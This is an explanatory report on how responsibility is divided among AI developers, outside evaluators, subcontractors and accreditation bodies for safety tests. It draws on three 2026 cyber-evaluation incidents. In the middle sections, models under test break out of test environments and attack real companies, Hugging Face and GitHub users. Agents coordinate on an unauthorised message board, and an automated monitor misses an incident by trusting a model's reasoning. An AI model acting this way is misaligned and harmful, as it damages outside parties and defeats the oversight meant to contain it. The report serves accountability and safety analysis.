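# Who is responsible for an AI safety test when it is outsourced or run by the developer

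## The parties to a safety test and what each can be responsible for

An AI safety test measures whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as help a novice build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or evade human oversight. The company that built the model has usually run these tests itself, before release and sometimes afterwards. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, who told a workshop in October 2024 that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside firms now run some of the tests and may subcontract parts of the work, and auditors have begun to check the tests that companies still run themselves. These arrangements add expertise and independence, but they also make it harder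 to say who is responsible when a test turns out to be wrong.

### What a test produces

People use "the result" of a safety test to mean the measured result, its interpretation and the decision about release, without distinguishing between them.

A measured result is a number or an observation, such as a model answering 62 of 100 virology questions correctly. Even this depends on many choices. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from a network of nine countries and the European Union, goes through them in order. Evaluators have to define what they mean to measure, select the questions, word the prompts and decide how to score the answers. They also have to draw out the model's best performance, which is called capability elicitation, because a model may perform below its ability on default settings. If another AI model does the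 grading, they should compare its marks with human judgement on a sample. Two competent evaluators could make these choices differently and report different numbers for the same model.

An interpretation connects the score to a risk. A score of 10 per cent may be strong or weak, and nobody can tell which without a baseline, such as the score of human experts. Judging what the score implies outside the test is harder. A model that does well on questions about pathogens might be able to help build a weapon, or it might only know microbiology. NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results from its guidance, so an evaluator could follow the guide fully and report a sound score without saying what it means.

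The developer decides whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the usual sequence in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The developer checks whether the model crosses a capability threshold, adds safeguards if it does, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum says outside assessments complement this internal process and do not replace it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) likewise treats them as additional evidence that helps inform deployment decisions, and neither publication describes an evaluator as having a veto.

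### Who takes part

The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the company that builds the model and decides whether to release it. An evaluator is an outside organisation that runs safety tests on the developer's model. Examples are METR, which measures how well AI systems work autonomously on long tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that scheme against the people in charge of them. A subcontractor takes on part of a test that an evaluator has agreed to perform. An auditor checks a developer's claims, tests and practices against stated criteria, and may or may not run tests of its own. An accreditation body formally recognises laboratories and auditors as competent for a defined kind of work, and a regulator enforces the law.

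One organisation can fill several of these roles. METR, for example, has tested OpenAI's models and reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote about its own models. A government body can act as an evaluator rather than a regulator, as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do when they test models before release.

### Doing the work, answering for it and paying

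Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to find out whether a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The evaluator writes the questions and the answer key, and pays a university laboratory to grade the model's answers. The key contains errors, and the laboratory marks dozens of correct answers wrong. The score comes out below the developer's danger threshold. The developer releases the model, and someone uses it to do harm.

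The laboratory did the grading and the evaluator wrote the key, so both contributed to the faulty work. The evaluator answers to the developer for the whole test, including the grading, because it promised a test and delivered a report. The developer answers to the regulator and the public for the release because it chose to rely on the report. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Depending on the contracts and on what a court decides, the laboratory, the evaluator, the developer or an insurer could pay, or the victim could bear the loss. People use "responsible" for doing the work, answering for it and paying for the harm, so two people who agree on the facts can argue for a long time because one means the grader and the other means the payer.

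In the example, nobody carried out the duty to check the answer key. Perhaps the evaluator expected the biologists to notice mistakes, while the biologists assumed the key was correct. This is an accountability gap, a duty in the testing chain that no party holds, or that each party believes another holds. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that accountability can become diluted when several organisations carry out an audit together. They warn separately of a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit. Either gap can exist without the other. For example, a contract might state who is liable for a bad answer key but not make anyone responsible for checking it.

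An accountability gap is likely to open when it comes to interpreting the results. The evaluator reports a score and assumes the developer will work out what it implies, while the developer takes the lack of a warning as reassurance.

### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

Much of the vocabulary in this section comes from ordinary product checks, where the terms have settled meanings. Conformity assessment is the general term for the procedure that shows whether a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. Testing measures how a thing performs. Auditing is wider, and Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. Certification is a formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. In accreditation, an accreditation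 body assesses the laboratories, auditors and certifiers themselves. EU law adds the notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to carry out third-party conformity assessment.

Accreditation is always for something in particular. Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, a page from the French accreditation body, gives a separate international standard for each activity:

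| Activity | Question it answers | Standard for accrediting those who do it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How does this item perform under a defined method? | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | Does this item meet the requirements? | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Validation and verification | Does this claim hold up? | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| Certification of management systems | Does this organisation run its processes as the standard requires? | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |

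*ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, from the American accreditation body IAS, describes accreditation as recognition of a laboratory's competence to perform the specific tests it lists in its scope. Accreditation to measure lead in paint therefore doesn't cover testing language models.

The terms first-, second- and third-party assessment also come from product testing. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the product is checked by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a bank that tests a model before buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of both maker and user. A developer's internal audit department is still a first party, no matter how separate its reporting line is, and Brundage and colleagues consider such departments too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own. Some cases don't fit these categories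 well. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, and a direct competitor is an outsider but has its own stake in the results.

An evaluator can accept a fee from the developer and still be independent, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. OpenAI states that it offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment contingent on results. It also reviews and approves what they publish, and refers to the assessor as "Supplier" in its contracts.

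### Three ways to arrange the work

Responsibility falls differently depending on who runs the test and who checks it. Three arrangements cover most of the ground.

1. In an outsourced test, an evaluator designs the test, runs all of it and reports the outcome.
2. In a subcontracted test, an evaluator or an accredited laboratory agrees to perform the test and passes part of it to a subcontractor.
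3. In a developer-run test, the developer designs and runs the test, and an auditor checks what it did.

Even when a test is outsourced and one outside organisation does all the testing, the developer still supplies the model and often part of the test environment, meaning the machines, network settings, software and instructions used in the test. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved before it was finished, and gave some of them versions with fewer safeguards. Somebody then has to establish how closely the tested version matches the one released to the public, and an evaluator with only remote access to the model cannot easily do that alone.

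Subcontracting adds a party that may have no contract with the developer. Subcontracting will probably be common for some time, because auditing a leading AI company requires knowledge of machine learning, security and governance, and perhaps of biology or chemistry. Brundage and colleagues expect that a single organisation will often not have all of this expertise.

When a developer runs its own test, the evidence comes from the party with the most to gain from a good result. The auditor has to make up for that, and the less it takes on trust, the more it can do so. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk is an early example. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits to reach the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels they propose.

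Real engagements mix these arrangements. A developer may run most of its tests itself, send the cybersecurity tests to an evaluator and ask an auditor to review all of them, so it makes sense to assign responsibility for each test separately.

### What "third-party tested" can mean

A claim that a third party tested a model does not establish the purpose of the test. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Assessments done for different purposes support quite different conclusions.

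In confirmation, an outsider examines the developer's own assessment. The outsider may re-run the developer's tests, review whether they are designed to measure the right thing, or check the reasoning from the evidence to the claim that the model is safe. OpenAI used a review of this kind for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published for anyone to download and modify. It wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure for these experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results. It recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Such a review can expose a badly designed test but, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

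In robustness work, an outside evaluator tests whether the developer's conclusion holds under different methods. The evaluator uses its own tasks and scoring, or attacks the model's safeguards as a criminal might. METR's measurements of GPT-5 are an example. Agreement between independent methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same method, because a repeat with identical prompts and scoring also repeats any flaws in them.

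Supplementation means that outside specialists add expertise or capacity to the developer's team. OpenAI, for instance, had biology experts try their own scenarios on a version of a model that refuses no requests and score how much it would help a novice. The Forum describes this work as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests, typically for the developer's internal use. So for assigning responsibility, supplementation is closer to first-party testing, however skilled the experts are.

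Published documents often do not let readers tell these parties apart. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that the safety reports developers publish with their models sometimes mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, without names or methods. Most evaluators had no more access to the model than an ordinary user.

### How far accreditation exists in late 2026

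As of October 2026, no scheme appears to accredit organisations to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) for dangerous capabilities. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described accreditation standards as in early stages, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending a programme to accredit auditors. The naming of an evaluator in a developer's safety report is therefore not evidence that the evaluator is accredited for that work.

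This is partly because accreditation requires a reasonably stable testing method. NIST, the American standards agency, has proposed an international standard for AI testing, but it is a high-level framework that prescribes no methods because they are changing too fast. The NAAIMES guide is more concrete, but following it confers no formal status. The guide also excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents and studies of how much a model helps a human user, which are among the most important tests for dangerous capabilities.

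Accreditation does exist in a related field. In June 2026 ANAB (2026), an American accreditation body, announced that it had accredited NVIDIA's Halos laboratory to ISO/IEC 17020. This was ANAB's first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI, such as robots, which ANAB contrasts with generative AI. NVIDIA owns the laboratory, which inspects systems that other companies build with NVIDIA's products, so accreditation evidently does not require a laboratory to be independent of every company with an interest in the technology.

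Security testing has gone further. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reported in August that CREST, a not-for-profit cybersecurity body, had begun to accredit firms that test systems built on language models. CREST assesses their staff, methods, quality controls and evidence, and expects them to test the whole system around the model. However, CREST is an industry body and its standard covers security weaknesses, so a firm could meet it without being able to judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

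ISO/IEC 42001 is even easier to misread. It is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation governs its use of AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* reported that the British and Dutch accreditation bodies had accredited BSI, a certification company, to issue these certificates. A developer can therefore be certified by an accredited body, but the certificate covers how the developer manages its work and contains no finding that any particular model passed any particular test.

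Governments are only starting to set up schemes for recognising AI evaluators. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria, including technical expertise and independence from the company under assessment. No developer has to hire such an organisation, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. For now, a contract that requires "an accredited evaluator" for a frontier model needs to name the accrediting body, the standard and the scope, because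 the nearest existing schemes cover robots, security flaws and management systems.

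## Three test failures in 2026 and who answered for them

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers and a government institute disclosed that models under test had acted against real people and companies outside the test. There were three cases, each with a different kind of tester. Irregular, a private security firm, was testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state body, was also testing models, and OpenAI was testing its own. To find out how well the models could hack, all three testers set them exercises on simulated networks with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so someone had to keep each exercise inside its network.

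| | Irregular's tests | UK AISI's test | OpenAI's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up? | Irregular built the environment; Anthropic's prompt described it to Anthropic's models | UK AISI | OpenAI |
| Who monitored it? | Irregular and Anthropic, neither closely enough to notice | UK AISI, with general security monitoring | OpenAI |
| Who found the fault? | Anthropic, up to seven months later | UK AISI, after three days | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its own test |
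| Who told the victims? | Anthropic told those its models had attacked; in OpenAI's case neither company says who did | UK AISI, partly through GitHub | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had already found the attack |
| Who accepted responsibility? | Anthropic for the repairs; Irregular's chief executive for an error in the set-up | UK AISI, for some of its design choices | OpenAI, for early signals it could have acted on |

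### Irregular: one evaluator and four developers

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The network was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was connected to it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. In the most serious, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

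Irregular had built the environments, but Anthropic's prompt told the models they had no internet access, so Anthropic was vouching for isolation it had not set up. It is also unclear who was running the tests. Anthropic lists them among the evaluations it regularly runs before a release, while Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running such simulations as part of Irregular's own work.

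Three more developers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test. Meta confirmed an incident the same week, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Google was the last of the three, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

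| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target and nobody notices | Anthropic |
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three other incidents takes place | Anthropic |
| May | Google's Gemini model gets into three companies' systems | Constantin |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its test records and stops all cyber evaluations | Anthropic |
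| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations | Anthropic |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic makes its three incidents public | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI makes its incident public | OpenAI |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms an incident | Martin |
| August | Anthropic discovers the January incident | Anthropic |
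| 9 September | Anthropic makes the January incident public | Anthropic |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents | Constantin |

Anthropic found the fault, but it began its search only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, which made up the three incidents, a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed anything, so the incidents might have stayed unknown without the review.

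The review also missed the January incident. Because there were many records and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, it had an AI agent search for the relevant ones, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs, with the January incident among them, in August while assembling records for METR, the outside evaluator it had asked to investigate. METR had not yet begun its review.

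Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported that this scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the scan works. However, a Claude model was checking the records of other Claude models. Anthropic also found that a different set of its automated monitors would have missed one of the four incidents, because the monitor classified the environment as simulated based on the tested model's written reasoning.

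It is less clear who told the victims in the other developers' cases. OpenAI wrote that affected third parties "were notified", and Irregular wrote that it had ensured they were, but neither said who notified them. According to Constantin, Irregular said in September that it had told the relevant developers in late July. If so, Irregular already knew that Google was affected when its spokesperson declined on 7 August to tell Martin whether the problem had reached any other clients. Irregular said it had waited for its customers to comment publicly before publishing its own report, out of respect for their processes. Contractors are normally discreet about their clients, but Irregular was best placed to know that the incidents had a common source. The public learned only after seven weeks that all four developers were involved.

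### How the companies explained the open connection

Everyone agrees that the internet access in Irregular's tests was a mistake. Anthropic attributed it to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and elsewhere in the same post to a misconfiguration that neither had known about. Who is at fault depends on which explanation is right. If the companies misunderstood each other, each may have done what it thought the other wanted, and the failure was that nobody wrote down whether the environment should be sealed off from the internet. If both wanted it sealed and somebody configured it wrongly, whoever built it and whoever should have checked it are at fault.

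Irregular's own report says only that internet access was made available unintentionally. It attributes a narrower mistake, giving a fictional company a name that turned out to match a real website, to "human oversight". At a conference in London on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation guards had not been set up as intended for these tests. Bloomberg summarised his explanation as human error and time pressure at Irregular. Lahav also used the word "misunderstanding", but his account mostly supports the reading that Irregular configured the environment wrongly and Anthropic didn't check it.

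The two companies also disagree about how many tests were affected. Irregular traced the whole issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the companies mean different things by "scenario". A developer would need to know which is right because Irregular disabled "the affected evaluation", which would be enough only if no other evaluation was affected.

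Irregular stressed that the problem was rare, occurring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is consistent with this. But this rate covers only runs in which a model attacked something real, and the connection was presumably open in many more. Irregular also says it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator working on that scale for several developers should expect a real attack every few releases.

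Time pressure is the explanation that would make the developers partly responsible. Irregular said its typical turnaround was 48 to 72 hours for evaluations that simulate whole corporate networks, but it did not say who sets these deadlines. If they come from the developers' release schedules, the developers contributed to the conditions in which Irregular made its error. Lahav told the conference that the fix was very straightforward and took less than a day. A check that would have prevented the incidents was probably just as simple, which makes the months before anyone noticed harder to excuse.

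Anthropic went further than the other developers in accepting the consequences. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless review culture, which looks for causes without assigning fault. Anthropic was promising to make the repairs but was careful not to say that it was to blame, and in the same post it listed checks that both companies could have made. This is a sensible way to get an environment fixed quickly, but a victim still wouldn't know whom to hold responsible.

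Anthropic later changed its mind about its own models' part in the incidents. In July it said the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developer intends. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It now thought they had discounted considerable evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise as a simulation, the worst of the models took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. So although Irregular had left the connection open, the outcome also depended partly on the model, which only the developer can change. Irregular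 disagreed, writing that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model.

### UK AISI: internet access without stated limits

UK AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. The developers' filters against hacking were off, which developers allow because UK AISI is a trusted tester. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

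According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks that the models were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. They did not explain what the models were allowed to do on the open internet. UK AISI said that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In effect, it relied on the developers' training to set a limit that its own instructions left out. Neither UK AISI nor OpenAI mentions any agreement that the training would do this.

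UK AISI also made the task harder than it meant to. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, and UK AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models to break the rules. It does not think this fully explains the violations, because models also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour UK AISI had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. General security monitoring had picked up the activity after the fact, and nobody had set up monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. Until the team noticed, outsiders were protected mainly by their own caution, and UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the attempts from succeeding.

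Telling other people took longer. UK AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August, six days after discovering the problem. Before publishing its account, it also notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and worked with GitHub to contact the users involved. Anthropic had taken four days from the start of its review to contact the organisations its models had attacked.

UK AISI made the most specific admission of the three cases. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also disclosed that it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to use them but had not applied them to these simulated networks. However, UK AISI described itself in the same report as a capable organisation with strong safety practices. At that point it was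 investigating itself and still discussing the scope of an outside review with METR.

The developers also had a part in this case, since they had allowed UK AISI to test their models without the usual filters. OpenAI responded by promising to review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access, and how it agrees on scope, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. A single review was to cover both UK AISI, a government body, and Irregular, a contractor, so OpenAI apparently thought both arrangements needed the same attention.

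### OpenAI: a test that one company ran by itself

During ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI built the environment, ran the test, monitored it and decided whether to stop it. No other company shared these responsibilities, but within OpenAI, several duties belonged to no team.

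A technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that the company had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent (a model working autonomously) using an unauthorised message board and also found cases of prohibited internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and added protections, and OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again by another route, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

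OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The events of 27 June support Axios's account. The monitoring worked, and staff correctly identified the test causing the trouble, but they then made a judgement that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI does not say what criteria they had for stopping a run or whether they would have needed someone's approval. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware in early July that agents were communicating with one another, or of how significant this was. The internal team that had noticed it in May evidently had no effective way to tell them.

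Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack first and then helped OpenAI identify itself as the source. In its first disclosure of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack, which it announced publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It began to suspect its own models on 20 July, after a separate alert led it to files containing Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of the credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

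According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has since changed its process so that staff are to receive an alert within 30 minutes when monitoring detects a problem, and the work will pause automatically if the problem is left unresolved. A run will therefore no longer continue just because an on-call responder sees no need to stop it.

OpenAI also brought in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent a total of six days at its premises. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They investigated the agents and established, for instance, that about 1,200 of them had used the message board, but their task was not to determine which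 people at OpenAI should have acted.

Even the period they covered is uncertain. In the version of the report on Redwood's website, Wijk and colleagues give the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. In a shorter post about the same work, Greenblatt (2026) writes that OpenAI defined the period as 7 to 13 July. Only the longer period includes the decision on 27 June not to stop the run, and neither includes the signals from May.

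Other outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate OpenAI's findings about its systems. But OpenAI had hired them to assist its outside lawyers, so they were not independent in the way METR and Redwood were meant to be. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its own processes for responding to such incidents. It was therefore left to OpenAI to determine which of its staff had failed to act, and why.

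### Duties that nobody held and duties that two parties shared

Nobody confirmed that Irregular's environments were sealed before the tests began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admitted that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security, but wrote that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It now asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They also have to confirm that the exercise can be solved and write instructions on what the model may and may not do. UK AISI has adopted similar checks for itself.

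In all three cases, somebody checked or judged something once, and nobody had the job of doing it again. Irregular looked for real companies with the same name when it designed its exercise and missed a little-known website. It now plans to repeat the search before each run, because people register new websites all the time. UK AISI had weighed the risk of internet access for weaker models. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted its tests, and its agents then found another. A duty to check an environment therefore needs a rule for when to repeat the check, for example before each run or whenever a more capable model arrives.

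Monitoring was a shared duty in Irregular's tests. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have read the records more thoroughly, and it had generally reviewed only a sample after the fact. Irregular pointed out that monitoring is difficult because a hacking test produces suspicious-looking activity even when it is going to plan. When two parties have access to the same records, each can reasonably assume that the other is reading them. Anthropic now asks the evaluator to monitor every run as it happens and to end any run that goes out of scope, and it has promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. This divides the duty more clearly, because the evaluator is responsible for monitoring the test and Anthropic for making sure the evaluator does so.

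Stopping a test is a separate duty from monitoring it. UK AISI's staff declared an incident and ended every run within an hour of their alert. OpenAI's staff also had an alert and found the cause, but they let the run continue for another week. An agreement or policy that provides only for monitoring therefore leaves out the decision that mattered most at OpenAI, which was whether to stop the run.

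Nobody had a clear duty to tell everyone affected by a fault at a shared evaluator. Each developer could disclose its own incident, and four did so separately. Irregular could have announced the common cause but deferred to its clients. Several companies may have had a duty to warn the same victim, because Irregular wrote that models from several of its customers had attacked the same website. The website's owner could have received several warnings, or none if each company left the warning to another.

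The duty to establish fault has not yet been fulfilled. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four of its incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, is extendable, and gives METR access to test records and to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are much broader than the six days at OpenAI. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026, but two of its other publications are easy to mistake for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on a report Anthropic wrote. The other publication, from 5 November, is about how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. It is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic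 using AI to speed up its own development?*

In August, Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had contacted them, and none of them answered. In November, Bloomberg described some of the models' actions as potentially illegal but mentioned no finding of fault by a court or regulator. Most public information about who was responsible still comes from the organisations that ran or commissioned the tests.

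## Subcontracting part of a test without losing responsibility for it

Four developers relied on Irregular's test environments, and none of them confirmed that the environments were sealed. Laboratories and certifiers of ordinary products run a similar risk when they subcontract work. Under their standards, they may subcontract part of a job but normally remain responsible to the customer for all of it. The standards were not written for dangerous-capability tests and bind only bodies that hold or want accreditation, but a developer and an evaluator can adopt them by contract.

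### The rules for laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories (current edition 2017), groups subcontracted testing with services such as calibration and equipment maintenance under "externally provided products and services". The *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018) from IECEx, a certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, reproduces the standard's requirements clause by clause.

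Before taking on the work, the laboratory must tell the customer which specific activities an outside provider will perform and get the customer's approval (clause 7.1.1 c). It needs criteria for choosing, monitoring and re-evaluating its providers, and must keep records of these activities (6.6.2). It must tell each provider what it wants done, which results it will accept and how competent the staff must be (6.6.3). It must make sure the work meets the laboratory's requirements before using it or giving it to the customer. The report must clearly identify results from outside providers (7.8.2.1 p). The laboratory is responsible for all the information in the report except what the customer supplied (7.8.2.2).

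The exception for customer-supplied information would be especially important in AI testing, where the developer supplies at least the model. Under the same clause, the laboratory must identify such information as the customer's and add a disclaimer if it could affect the validity of the results. If the customer provided the sample, the report must state that the results apply to the sample as received. So if a developer supplied an early checkpoint, an evaluator following the standard would be responsible for the score it reported for that checkpoint, and the developer would be responsible for any claim that the released model would have scored the same.

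The labelling rule has exceptions. A laboratory can leave out any item the standard lists for a report if it has valid reasons, and the customer can agree to a simplified version, as long as the omitted information is readily available (7.8.1.3). A two-page summary might therefore comply with the standard without mentioning that a subcontractor did the grading. Anyone relying on a published summary should ask for the full report before assuming that the named laboratory did all the work.

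Under clause 5.3, a laboratory also cannot claim to meet the standard for activities that outside providers perform "on an ongoing basis". European Accreditation's *42.4 Question on Externally provided products and services*, an answer from the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, confirms that a laboratory may use an outside provider permanently but cannot claim accreditation for that part. An accredited evaluator that always sent its biology tests elsewhere could not present them as accredited work. The clause does not specify how many jobs make subcontracting ongoing rather than occasional, so a developer should ask how often the evaluator has performed this kind of test with its own staff.

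### When the customer chooses the subcontractor

The 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 made a laboratory responsible to its customer for a subcontractor's work, unless the customer or a regulator had specified which subcontractor to use (clause 4.5.3, reproduced in NIST's *Internal Audit Checklist*). The exception makes sense because the laboratory had not been free to choose the subcontractor in those cases.

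Neither the rule nor the exception is in the current edition. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018), from Australia's accreditation body, notes that the revision removed the requirement that the laboratory be responsible to the customer for a subcontractor's work. The laboratory is still responsible for the information in its report, and that clause does not distinguish between a subcontractor the laboratory chose and one the customer chose. An evaluator that cites the old exception is relying on a superseded text.

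Suppose a developer insists that a particular university department grade its model's answers. Under the 2017 edition, the evaluator is still responsible for the grades in its report, even though it didn't choose the department. It can refuse the job or write the old exception into the contract. A fair version would probably make the developer responsible for the choice of department and the evaluator responsible for checking the grades before using them. The arrangement also puts impartiality at risk, because the developer could pick lenient graders. The evaluator must identify such risks and show how it eliminates or minimises them (4.1.4 and 4.1.5).

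In other respects the revision made the rules stricter. The 2005 edition required the customer's approval only "when appropriate", while the 2017 edition always requires it. But the 2017 edition replaced the required register of all subcontractors with records of how the laboratory evaluates and monitors them. According to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from the British accreditation body UKAS, the 2026 edition of the standard for inspection bodies makes such registers mandatory and significantly broadens the controls on outside providers. ANAB accredited NVIDIA's Halos laboratory to ISO/IEC 17020, so this is the closest the rule on registers has come to AI.

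### What a certifier cannot pass on

ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, services and processes, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers those that certify management systems, including AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Under both standards, a certifier may outsource evidence gathering but not the certification decision.

Clause 4.1.1 of ISO/IEC 17065, reproduced in a second checklist from IECEx, requires a certifier to be a legal entity that can be held legally responsible for all its certification activities. Clause 6.2.2 allows the certifier to outsource evaluation only to bodies that meet the relevant standard for that work, which for testing is ISO/IEC 17025. The certifier must have a legally binding contract with each body, covering confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and keep a list of approved providers. It takes responsibility for everything it outsources. It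 must also inform the client in advance so that the client can object, which is a weaker right than a laboratory customer's right of approval.

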